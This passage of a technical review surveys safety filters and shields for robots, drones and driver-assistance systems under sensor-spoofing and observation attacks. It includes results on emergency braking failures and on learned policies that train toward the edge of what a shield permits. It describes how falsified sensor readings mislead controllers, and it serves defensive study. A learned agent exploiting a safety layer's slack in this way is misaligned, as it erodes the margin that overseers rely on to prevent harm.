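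*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a drone. Real sensors are noisy, so even unfalsified readings never fit a state perfectly. The filter therefore finds the state that best fits each group of sensors, and discards the group only if the misfit exceeds a known noise limit. Each candidate state becomes a small region instead of a point, and the filter adds a safety margin to cover the region. A drone's full equations of motion are nonlinear, but its autopilot follows velocity commands well enough for the filter to use a simple linear model of horizontal flight.

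The drone had to fly between four points near the corners of a square without leaving the square. One of its two position feeds was false in one of four ways: stuck at a constant value, scaled down, shifted or noisy. The noise and a shift of 0.5 metres did no serious harm in simulation, but the constant and scaled readings led the drone out of the square despite an ordinary safety filter. A shift of 1.5 metres did the same to a real drone in a square 6 metres wide. In all these cases, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route after the researchers switched on the secure filter.

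The flights are evidence that the computation works on real hardware, but they were an easy test of the sensors. The researchers made the second feed by copying the first and added the false readings in software, so the feeds otherwise matched exactly, unlike those of two independent sensors. The runs in which the drone had already left the square show recovery from a violation more than prevention of one.

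Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) study nonlinear systems in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks*. They prove that with an exact model and 2s-sparse observability, the secure filter always has a solution and keeps the system safe. With only s-sparse observability, the system is safe as long as the filter has a solution at every step, which is generally hard to check in advance. If the model is slightly wrong, each group of unattacked sensors determines the state only to within a radius δ. With 2s-sparse observability, every candidate for the past state then lies within 4δ of the true one.

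They simulated a wheeled robot that had to stay in a band 6 metres wide, with two of its five sensors giving false readings. Any three sensors were enough to determine the robot's state, except when it stood still or drove exactly along one of the axes. Without the secure filter, the robot left the band while its remote controller received readings of a normal journey. With the filter, the robot stayed inside the band, and the filter intervened only near the edge.

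All these guarantees assume a certain number of false sensors, and whether that number is right depends on the hardware and its surroundings. Two satellite receivers count as two sensors in the theory, but one false satellite signal could mislead both. The guarantees also depend on an accurate model. If the example vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² on a wet road while the model assumes 8 m/s², the predicted distance is off by 1 metre after one second of braking. If the noise limit is well below 1 metre, the filter might discard the accurate sensors because their readings don't match the model's prediction.

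### When no action is safe for every candidate

If the example vehicle were driving at its usual 20 m/s with the same two distance readings, the shorter one, 24 metres, would give h = −1, and no braking rate would satisfy the inequality. Full braking would still be the best choice for both candidates, but if the shorter reading were correct, the vehicle would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. A filter that had tracked both candidates from further away would have slowed the vehicle before this point.

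This case is relatively harmless because braking harder is never wrong when the only danger is ahead. Suppose instead that one candidate state has an obstacle close ahead, and the other has a clear road but a lorry close behind. The car must brake fully in the first state and must not do so in the second, so although each state has a safe action, none is safe in both. Tan, Sundar and colleagues accept that under some attacks no action can remove the risk.

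The theorem in *GUARDIAN* rules out this conflict by assuming that candidates near the edge of the safe set share a safe control. That assumption is plausible for a single obstacle, but much less so in a narrow corridor with walls on both sides.

On the drone, the filter commands zero velocity when it finds no solution. Stopping is safe because the drone only has to stay inside the square and can hover anywhere in it. An aeroplane cannot hover, so it has no such command. Cosner and colleagues mention another standard technique, which lets the filter violate the inequality by as little as possible. The filter then always finds a solution, but the guarantee is weaker.

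An attacker can make a false state look as likely as the true one, so it is hard to justify weighing the candidates by probability, as the belief-based shields do for the taxiing aircraft. More independent sensors would solve the problem, since only one candidate remains when the system is 2s-sparse observable and the model is exact. Designers who can't add sensors can restrict the safety rule to quantities the attacker can't confuse, such as the velocities in the planar example. Tan, Ong and colleagues also suggest that a robot start in a safe place and stay still until it has collected enough readings to list the candidates.

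## Corrupted observations that reach the policy as well

The guarantees in the previous section hold whatever action the policy proposes. In practice, a well-trained policy seldom proposes a dangerous action, so it may prevent an accident even when the shield is wrong. It no longer provides this protection when the same false reading causes both the policy and the shield to err.

Suppose the example vehicle's policy brakes gently. At 20 m/s, it starts braking at 4 m/s² when the obstacle appears to be 50 metres away, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop. The shield forces full braking at 8 m/s² once the remaining distance is v²/16 or less. The policy and the shield each have a distance sensor, and either sensor may overstate the distance by 5 metres.

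| Sensor that reads 5 m too long | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | The policy stops the vehicle in time |
| The policy's | The shield takes over 5 m from the obstacle and stops the vehicle in time |
| The shield's | The policy stops the vehicle in time |
| Both | The vehicle hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, and the shield never intervenes |

In the last case, the shield keeps calculating that the vehicle can stop in half the remaining distance, so it approves the gentle braking until the crash.

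If only the shield's sensor is wrong, the vehicle is safe because this particular policy brakes early, but a reckless policy would crash. The shield's guarantee holds for any policy if only the policy's sensor is wrong, so designers who can protect only one sensor well should use that sensor for the shield. Someone who falsifies the policy's sensor could still make the vehicle stop for no reason or miss its destination, but could not cause a collision that the shield can prevent.

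In many designs, the policy and the shield use the same sensor, so a corrupted reading reaches both. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, the agent and the shield's state estimator both receive the environment's observations. The taxiing tests by Scarbro and Mangal also include this effect, because their neural network controller picks actions from the same history of readings as the shield. By contrast, the secure filters of Tan and colleagues reconstruct the state from several sensors, so they can protect a system even when its policy is completely deceived.

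### Why the best policy is fragile

Policies trained to respect a safety limit, but with no shield, show what false observations do to the policy alone. The usual model for such training is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a safety cost to the reward. If V_r(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π and V_c(π) its expected total cost, training looks for the policy that solves

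maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ,

where κ is the cost limit the designers set.

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) studied an adversary who can change each number in the policy's observation by at most ε. They call a policy "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy within the safety limit. Every tempting policy must break the safety limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

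A false observation changes the action a policy takes in a given true state, even though the policy's code stays the same. The policy and the falsification together therefore act as a different policy. If this combined policy earns more reward than the best safe policy, it is called a tempting policy and must be unsafe. An adversary can thus cause violations just by trying to raise the reward, and an operator who watches for falling reward will not notice the attack.

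The best policy also has no margin to absorb an error. Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 per run at an average cost of 10, a faster one earns 160 at a cost of 60, and the limit is 25. An agent that picks the faster policy at random in 30% of runs earns 118 on average, at a cost of exactly 25. As long as some of the allowed cost is unused and a tempting policy exists, a mixture like this can earn more. Liu and colleagues prove that when policies can switch between behaviours in this way, the optimum uses up the whole limit. Any change that raises its cost then breaks the limit. (Policies can also end up close to a safety limit without any attack, which is the subject of a later section.)

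They also bound the damage from a single false observation. If changes of size ε shift the policy's action probabilities by at most Lε, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε × (pC + γC / (1 − γ)).

C is the highest cost of one step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step, and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Liu and colleagues take the term with p as a reason to stay away from unsafe states. With C = 1, γ = 0.99 and Lε = 0.05, however, the bound rises only from 9.9 to 10 as p goes from 0 to 1, so this term matters far less than L, the smoothness of the policy. With the same numbers, their bound for a run in which every observation is false exceeds 20,000, although the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. The bounds help explain what makes a policy vulnerable but are too loose to serve as guarantees.

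### Training on false observations

In the 2022 study, Liu and colleagues address this problem by training the policy on false observations. During training, a simulated adversary alters what the policy observes, and the learning algorithm maximizes the reward while keeping the cost within the limit under these alterations. The alterations start small and grow, because a strong adversary at the start would keep the agent from exploring. Liu and colleagues trained one version against alterations that raise the reward and another against alterations that raise the cost.

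They tested the method on a simulated car, drone and four-legged "ant". In the Run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or speeding. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The table shows the average reward and cost per run for an ordinary constrained policy and for one trained against observations altered to raise the reward. The altered observations in the table are chosen for the same purpose.

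| Task | Ordinary, true observations | Ordinary, altered observations | Robust, true observations | Robust, altered observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 498 / 0 | 552 / 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0 | 359 / 79 | 226 / 0 | 242 / 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 714 / 121 | 596 / 0 | 679 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 296 / 89 | 275 / 0 | 281 / 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 122 / 20 | 358 / 0.5 | 364 / 2.4 |
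| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 232 / 81 | 123 / 0.5 | 129 / 3.0 |

In four of the six tasks, the ordinary policy's reward rose along with its cost. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward fell sharply, so an operator watching it would have noticed. The theory assumes a perfect policy and predicts a rise only if the alterations are large enough to push the reward above the optimum.

Robust training lowered the cost in every task, but it also lowered the reward on true observations by 11% to 49%. Training on random noise worked poorly in comparison. On Car-Run, the cost under reward-raising alterations was still 184 after that training.

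Older robustness tests can also make a policy look safer than it is. A standard test alters observations to change the policy's actions as much as possible. This lowered the reward but often did not increase safety violations, probably because a robot that performs its task badly may never get near the danger. On Car-Circle, this test caused fewer violations than random noise.

In theory, a policy that stays within the cost limit against the worst possible adversary is safe against every alteration of the same size. But the researchers could only approximate that adversary. In three of the six tasks, the ordinary policy committed clearly more violations when alterations were chosen to raise the reward than when they were chosen to raise the cost directly. This couldn't have happened if the search for the highest cost had succeeded. The low costs in the last column were therefore measured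 against particular adversaries, and a better search might find higher costs.

Liu and colleagues also warn that the training is demanding, because the agent has to act on false observations while it collects data, and that it may be unstable in complex problems. Xiong et al. (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, avoid this risky data collection by altering the observations after the data is recorded. Their defence detects altered observations at runtime and tries to clean them.

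### A second test of the hardened policies

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* that an attacker can cause safety violations by altering a controller's observations, even if the attacker knows the controller only from recordings of safe behaviour. They also tested six hardened policies released by Liu and colleagues.

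Three of these were trained on altered observations or random noise. The other three were trained with a consistency penalty, which applies when the policy changes its action probabilities in response to an altered observation. The table gives the average safety cost per run under attacks that alter observations by up to 0.10.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
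| On reward-raising alterations | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| On cost-raising alterations | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| On random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Consistency penalty, action-changing alterations | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Consistency penalty, cost-raising alterations | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Consistency penalty, reward-raising alterations | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

The best policy, trained with a consistency penalty on observations altered to raise the cost, cut the cost on CarCircle from 96.8 to 0.8. An attacker with access to the policy's gradients, which measure how its actions change with small changes in the input, still raised it to 7.5. The protection also lowered the return on true observations, which on DroneRun was 553, compared with 1,137 for the ordinary policy. Fan and colleagues excluded one policy because it earned almost nothing even without an attack.

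Training on false observations helped against random noise but much less against the attack, and on DroneRun it made the policy more vulnerable. This reverses the 2022 ranking, in which such training beat the consistency penalty. The larger alterations in the new test may explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with changes of up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, while the new test used changes twice as large for the car and four times as large for the drone. A policy that has learned to cope with small errors may fail badly on larger ones.

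The figure of 0.8 is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the 2022 tests, policies trained with the same penalty had an average cost of about 90 on Car-Circle when an adversary who could use the policy's own cost estimates made smaller alterations. That figure is an average over five policies, while Fan and colleagues tested one policy for each combination of task and training method. Their policy may have been unusually good, or their attack may have missed its weaknesses. Neither 0.8 nor 7.5 is an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

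Fan and colleagues point out that a low total cost can also mislead, because a run that ends early collects no further cost. The total can therefore fall even while the policy violates its limits more often per step. Test results should include the violation rate per step and the share of runs that end early, along with the total.

Degrading the recordings an attacker might learn from was an unreliable defence. Fan and colleagues added noise or random behaviour to the recordings and repeated the attack. The safety cost fell in 14 of 15 conditions on DroneCircle, but it changed little on CarCircle and often rose on DroneRun, in one case 25-fold.

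On CarRun, policies trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly than the ordinary policy and therefore earned 7% to 15% less reward, but they were safer under attack. They incurred no safety cost under alterations of up to 0.10, even when the attacker had access to their gradients. At 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. This fits the theory from 2022, because a policy that stays well below the speed limit can tolerate some error without exceeding it.

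### Replacing suspect observations

Hardening a policy requires retraining it, and all the training methods above prepare it for alterations of limited size. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Observation Shielding*, Mccalmon, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a runtime addition to an existing policy, aimed at large alterations. Although they call it shielding, it replaces observations rather than actions. A model predicts the next observation, a detector looks for signs of an attack, and the system uses the prediction when it needs to override a suspect observation.

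Suppose the example vehicle is driving at 20 m/s and its last trusted distance reading was 60 metres. One second later the model predicts 40 metres. If the sensor then reads 55 metres, the policy receives the predicted 40 metres instead and can brake in time.

Mccalmon and colleagues tested the method on an ant and a one-legged hopper in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on a pendulum. They report that it was safer and more efficient than leading robustness methods when observations were heavily altered. In these simple mechanical systems, the next observation follows closely from the current state and action, which favours a method based on prediction.

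Predictions get worse the longer the system goes without a trusted reading. If the vehicle is travelling at 21 m/s but the model assumes 20, the predicted distance is 5 metres too long after five seconds, the same error as the false reading in the crash above. The model also can't predict that a pedestrian will suddenly step onto the road. If the detector wrongly classifies this sudden change as an attack, the system discards the reading that shows the pedestrian.

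The detector can also miss an attack. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020), which combines a detector with a shield and demonstrates the defence on a simulated ant, stresses that the defence has to work against attacks that were not in the detector's training data. Whatever its training, the detector will miss a false reading that agrees with the prediction.

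Placing the substitution ahead of both the policy and the shield can protect both from a false reading. But both then depend on the same prediction, so an error in the model can make the policy propose a dangerous action and the shield approve it, just as a false reading could without the substitution.

### Certifying safety for a bounded change

These experiments cannot rule out alterations that the testers did not try, but a certificate can, because it covers every alteration up to a stated size. In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024) present what they describe as the first method for certifying the safety of a class of policies with complex inputs such as images.

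They start from the premise that safety depends on the true state and can't be defined on raw images. A collision, for example, depends on distances, which no rule about pixel values captures directly. They therefore assume that the true state is known during training, as it is in a simulator, and use it to train policies that also predict the state. After training, the policy receives only images.

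For the example vehicle, a certificate might be based on a proof that no permitted change to the image can make the estimated distance more than 5 metres too long. Braking 5 metres early would then cover every permitted change, including those nobody has thought of.

Wu and colleagues also propose two ways to train these policies on altered inputs. In their experiments, this training improved certified safety while keeping the reward high and the state predictions accurate. The theory assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it does not cover random gusts and skids.

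The certificate is stronger evidence than the tests of observation shielding, but only for alterations within its bound. Observation shielding is meant for larger alterations, and its safety against them depends on the detector and the predictor.

A certificate for a policy acting alone may not hold once a shield is added, because a shield that receives false observations may replace a safe action with a dangerous one. When the policy and the shield use the same sensor, the proof has to cover both together.

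## Emergency braking under camera and lidar attacks

Almost all tests so far have used research prototypes. The closest evidence from production software comes from driver assistance, where automatic emergency braking overrides another controller much as a shield does. That controller usually combines cruise control with lane keeping and isn't a reinforcement-learning policy.

Findings about false readings and conflicting overrides are therefore relevant to shields. But nobody trained the driver-assistance controllers against the emergency brake, so the tests can't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the brake's errors.

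Emergency braking also usually lacks a proof based on a safe set. A typical system brakes when the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) falls below a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1.2 seconds, the example vehicle would start braking 24 metres from the obstacle. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s even with perfect sensors.

### A camera attack on a driver-assistance system

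Studies of attacks on vehicle perception tend to test single components, according to the review *SoK* (2026). In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead tested a whole system by connecting OpenPilot, which supports more than 300 car models, to the driving simulator MetaDrive. In six scenarios, the car approached slower traffic at 50 mph (about 22 m/s), and in some of these the vehicle ahead braked suddenly or another car cut in.

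An adversarial patch is a pattern that makes a neural network misread a camera image. The researchers changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts reported in earlier attack studies, instead of showing patches to the camera. The results therefore describe what happens after a patch has worked, not how often patches work. In one third of the runs, the altered outputs placed the vehicle ahead too far away, in another third they gave the lane the wrong curve, and in the rest they did both.

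The study compared three main interventions:

- **Emergency braking** used either the corrupted camera data or separate data that the researchers assumed to be correct. It applied full force when the time to collision fell below v/9.8 seconds, where v is the car's speed in m/s. For the example vehicle, this would be 41 metres from the obstacle.
- **A command check** blocked acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking above 3.5 m/s².
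- **A simulated driver** braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger.

Without intervention, the car collided or left its lane in every attacked run. The table shows the percentage of these accidents that each combination prevented.

| Interventions | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking on camera data | 19 | 40 | 26 |
| Braking on separate data | 100 | 41 | 42 |
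| Driver | 40 | 48 | 69 |
| Driver and command check | 45 | 46 | 38 |
| Driver, check, braking on camera data | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Driver, check, braking on separate data | 100 | 53 | 52 |

The source of the brake's data mattered most when the attack falsified the distance. An overstated distance makes the time to collision look longer than it is, so a brake that relied on the camera usually failed to prevent the crash. The 100% figure assumes that the separate data are always right, which no real sensor achieves.

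Emergency braking can't steer, but it prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by a false curve, by stopping the car before it left the lane. Separate data made hardly any difference here because the attack didn't change the distance.

Reaction time mattered most for steering. A driver who reacted within 1 second prevented 78% of the accidents caused by a false curve, compared with 40% for one who took 3.5 seconds. With a false distance, the figures were 53% and 42%. The driver, the check and camera-based braking together prevented 47% of false-curve accidents on normal roads, but 18% when the researchers cut road grip by 75%, as on ice.

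OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of the 120 runs without an attack, and ten of those crashes happened when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. Some of the crashes in the attacked runs might therefore have happened anyway.

### Interventions that get in each other's way

When both errors occurred, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, the check and emergency braking together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking, which had the highest priority and overrode the driver. This is plausible, since a car drifting out of its lane needs steering more than braking.

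However, the paper's figures don't fit this explanation well. The rate fell to 38% with the command check alone and rose again with emergency braking added. The check therefore seems the more likely cause, although the paper doesn't explain how it would do so much harm. Testing the driver with emergency braking but without the check would help settle the question.

An override can also replace one kind of accident with another. Chen and colleagues tested a learned backup controller that received correct sensor data and took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. When OpenPilot received a false distance, the backup cut the share of runs that ended in a forward collision from 83% to 2%, but the share in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 18% to 66%. This result would look like a success under a shield specification that covers only forward collisions.

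### Four kinds of lidar error

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) studied what happens when physical objects on or near the road mislead lidar. They simulated an emergency brake with a threshold of 1.2 seconds and a cruise control that kept at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. After 720 normal runs in six traffic scenarios, they repeated the scenarios with errors typical of such attacks. Like Chen and colleagues, they added the errors to the perception software's output.

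The controllers worked as designed, but their design relied on perception errors being rare, brief and unrelated from one moment to the next. Each type of error violated at least one of these conditions.

| Error | Assumption that failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real vehicle disappears for more than 0.4 s | Detected objects stay detected | Collisions in 27% of highway runs |
| A non-existent obstacle appears | Detected obstacles are real | Emergency braking in 42% of highway runs |
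| Distances read 20% too long | Distance errors don't persist in one direction | Braking 0.5 s late on highways |
| Detections flicker on and off | Detections are stable over time | Alternate braking and accelerating in 52% of runs |

The collisions in the first row happened after the vehicle had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its hazard estimate, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average. The example vehicle travels 12 metres in that time, so it would start braking 13 metres from the obstacle instead of 25 and hit it at about 14 m/s.

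The percentages may be unreliable because the figures for normal driving contradict each other. The lowest time to collision in those runs was reportedly 1.6 seconds, yet the emergency brake, which is set to engage below 1.2 seconds, engaged in 6% of them. The explanations of how the controllers fail are more convincing than the exact rates.

### When the intervention is the danger

A missed hazard leaves the vehicle unprotected, and a false alarm makes it brake needlessly. In most of the earlier examples, a needless intervention only reduced reward or left the system stuck, but on a road it can cause a crash. If two vehicles travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind can stop in time only if it follows by more than its driver's reaction time. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react has to stay 50 metres behind the example vehicle, and many drivers follow more closely.

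Such crashes already happen without an attacker. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) describes a recall of more than 421,000 vehicles whose camera software could trigger emergency braking unnecessarily. Hyundai found 376 reports related to the system, including four of rear-end crashes that allegedly injured four people. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* mentions a US investigation into false braking on heavy trucks. The investigation began with hundreds of reports, including 24 that involved a crash and one that involved a death.

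Some false alarms are less serious. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) reports that US regulators closed an investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas partly because they considered the hazard low. The cars slowed by 10 to 20 mph without stopping, and the fault was in the cruise control, not the emergency brake.

Reducing missed braking usually means accepting more false braking, and vice versa. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an emergency brake for a learned driving policy in a simulation contest. An early version braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also braked falsely in 29 of 46 runs without a collision. The contest's scoring rewarded cautious braking because it did not penalize a car for being hit from behind. The paper warns that such braking would be a severe hazard on real roads.

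Ganiuly and colleagues tested safeguards that leave the perception software unchanged. One allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle appeared in three consecutive frames, which cut false alarms by 64%. Another made the car drive more slowly while detections were unstable. In highway tests where vehicles vanished from the car's detections, this cut collisions from 27% to 9%. It also increased average travel time by 7%.

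The three-frame rule worked partly because the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds in 73% of the false braking events. A longer attack would pass the test. The rule also delays braking for real hazards. At ten frames a second, the example vehicle covers another 4 metres between the first frame and the third. If an obstacle first appeared at 25 metres, the vehicle would hit it at 8 m/s instead of stopping just in time.

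### Should the brake have its own sensor?

Like the learned policies in the previous section, the two studies raise the question of whether the safety layer should read the same sensor as the controller it oversees. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a rule about which information the safety layer and the controller can share. Its safety layer finds obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm and brakes if the learned driving system misses one. The safety layer may use an output of the learned system, such as the position of the lane markings, if that output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it.

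Information about lane markings can greatly reduce false alarms. In ten simulated runs past an obstacle in the next lane, the car completed the route once without this information and seven times with it. The car never hit the obstacle in either case.

The safety layer must not use the output of any stage that feeds into the learned detector, because one fault there could mislead both. If such a stage and the detector have both failed, the risk of an unsafe action is f₁ × f₃, where f₃ is the probability that the fault spreads to the safety layer and f₁ is the probability that a missed obstacle leads to an unsafe action. This risk would be zero if the safety layer and the detector did not share the stage.

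The same reasoning counts against sharing a sensor between layers, since everything after the sensor depends on its data. But Bansal and colleagues use lidar in both layers in their tests, and they assume that sensors never fail, so their guarantee doesn't cover the attacks described here.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) separates the emergency brake more fully from the main driving system. The brake has its own lidar and decision rules, and takes only the planned path from the main system. Even if that path is based on false camera data, the brake still checks the right place for obstacles, because the vehicle will follow the path.

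In simulated tests at up to 30 km/h, with noisy readings but no attacks, the decision rule commanded braking in 99.95% of the avoidable collisions when a vehicle ahead braked. When a small target crossed the path, it did so in 76%, with false alarms in 1.1% of the runs that would not have ended in a collision. These figures count braking commands, whether or not the braking prevented the crash. In the crossing runs, the command came on average only 0.35 seconds before the expected impact, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start responding.

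*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging sensor redundancy by the failures it covers rather than by the number of sensors. Two identical cameras might misread the same adversarial patch, whereas a radar doesn't depend on the image.

Designers also have to decide what the brake should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose each of two independent sensors misses 10% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of cases. The table shows the error rates for two simple rules, with and without an attacker controlling one sensor.

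| Rule | Normal: missed / false | Attack hides an obstacle: missed | Attack adds a false obstacle: false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects an obstacle | 1% / 2% | 10% | 100% |
| Brake only if both do | 19% / 0.01% | 100% | 1% |

Braking when either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle protects against attacks that hide obstacles from one sensor, but it lets an attacker stop the vehicle at will by faking an obstacle in one of them. Requiring both sensors to report an obstacle makes false stops harder to cause, but an attacker can then prevent braking by hiding a real obstacle from just one sensor. The filters that stay safe for every candidate state brake when either sensor reports an obstacle, which is risky in dense traffic.

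A milder response can reduce both risks. When only one sensor reports a distant obstacle, the vehicle could ease off the accelerator, as the car tested by Bansal and colleagues does for obstacles in the next lane. If the example vehicle slows from 20 to 15 m/s, its stopping distance falls from 25 to 14 metres. It then has more time to find out which sensor is right, and the driver behind has more time to react.

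## Policies that operate at the edge of what the shield allows

A reinforcement-learning policy may train entirely under a shield, and over thousands of episodes it adapts to whatever the shield allows. The driver-assistance controllers in the previous section, by contrast, never trained with the emergency brake that overrode them.

### Why reward leads to the boundary

Suppose the example vehicle earns more the sooner it stops in front of an obstacle 45 metres away. A policy that brakes evenly over the whole distance takes 4.5 seconds. A policy that holds 20 m/s for the first 20 metres and then brakes at 8 m/s² takes 3.5 seconds. Both are safe according to the shield's model, so nothing offsets the reward for stopping a second sooner. Training therefore moves the braking point closer to the obstacle until it reaches 25 metres, the closest the shield allows.

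The worn brakes described earlier slow the vehicle at only 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop, but the shield still requires 25. The first policy stops in time because it brakes at 4.4 m/s². The second hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. The shield underestimates the stopping distance by 15 metres in both cases, but this causes a collision only for the policy that uses all the room the shield allows.

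If the best reward lies well inside the safe set, the policy stays there, and even large errors in the shield at the boundary could go unnoticed. Those errors become dangerous in tasks where reward keeps increasing up to the boundary, as it often does when it depends on speed, distance or fuel.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, counted how often policies reach a limit. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit, which is about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from its target and falls as it gets closer. In one set of docking runs, the shield intervened in 242 of 349 steps on average.

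Agents trained without a shield were almost as bad. When the researchers tested them with the shield on, it intervened in 269 of 451 steps, so the reward evidently pushed the agents toward the limit. Penalizing each intervention during training cut the number to about one per run. Docking then took twice as long because the agents stayed below the limit.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) deliberately had a drone follow a figure-eight that ran slightly outside the permitted area, so good tracking meant flying along the boundary. The filter's guarantee assumed a limit on how far the drone's motion could differ from the model's prediction. On the real drone, the largest error they measured was about 2.5 times the limit they gave the filter, because they had treated the largest errors as outliers and set the limit at the mean plus three standard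 deviations. That is a reasonable way to avoid a very conservative filter, but the guarantee then doesn't cover errors that have already occurred, and a drone at the boundary has no margin for them.

### One per cent, a hundred times

A shield that permits some risk has a second weakness, which needs no error in the model at all. Suppose it allows any action with at most a 1% chance of a violation. If the policy takes such an action n times, the probability of at least one violation is

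1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 5% for five actions, 18% for twenty and 63% for a hundred. A policy that needs the risky action three times in a run fails in 3% of runs. One that earns a little more by taking it at every step fails in most of them, under the same shield and with every single action inside the limit. The (βγ)^H bound for the taxiing aircraft shrinks over a run for the same reason.

Designers could lower the limit per step to about 0.05%, which would keep the total risk over 100 steps below 5%. But a limit per step doesn't account for how much risk the agent has already taken. The shield would therefore also block a single action with a 1% risk in an otherwise risk-free run, although that run would be well within the 5%.

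### Thresholds relative to the safest action

A fixed limit can also leave the agent with nothing to do. If every available action has a risk of at least 10%, a 1% limit blocks them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, which first circulated in 2018, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows action a in state s if

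δ × risk(s, a) ≤ min over a′ of risk(s, a′).

Here risk(s, a) is the probability of a violation after action a if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The designers choose δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest action, with δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The shield always allows the safest action, so the agent always has an action available.

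The rule has the odd side effect of making the shield more lenient in more dangerous situations. If a risk-free action exists, the right-hand side is zero, so any δ above zero blocks every action that carries any risk. If the safest action has a 30% risk, δ = 0.5 allows an action with a 60% risk.

It also lets risk add up, as in the four-step example in the first section. The calculation again assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the current step. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability.

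The Pac-Man experiments by Jansen and colleagues show a related limit. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using the ghosts' observed behavior. Over 300 training games on a small map with one ghost, it raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts Pac-Man never won, with or without the shield. They explain that ten steps were too few to keep him from being encircled. The shield could therefore allow every move that led him into the trap.

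They also loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress, and tighten it again once progress resumes. This helps an agent that the shield has left stuck. But stalling then gives the agent access to actions the shield would otherwise block, and if those actions earn high reward, training could in principle reinforce the stalling.

### Charging risk to a budget

A violation budget solves the problem of accumulation by capping the total risk of a run. The designers set the cap, for example at 5%, and the shield subtracts the risk of each action from what remains. The agent can take the 1% action five times, and after that it has to act safely until the run ends.

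Simple subtraction works if a risk-free action is always at hand. Otherwise the shield must hold back enough to cover the risks the agent can't avoid later. Let b be the remaining budget in state s and β(s′), as in the section on estimated probabilities, the lowest violation probability the agent can still achieve from s′. The shield allows action a if it can assign a budget b(s′) to every possible next state so that

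Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s′) ≤ b, with b(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′.

β is 1 for a state in which the violation has already happened, so an action with a 1% chance of reaching such a state uses 0.01 of the budget. If the budget is 5%, this leaves 0.04 for the other 99% of cases, so the budget in each of them is 0.04/0.99, or 4.04%. After five such actions about 0.1% remains, too little for a sixth. The probability of a violation over the five actions is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

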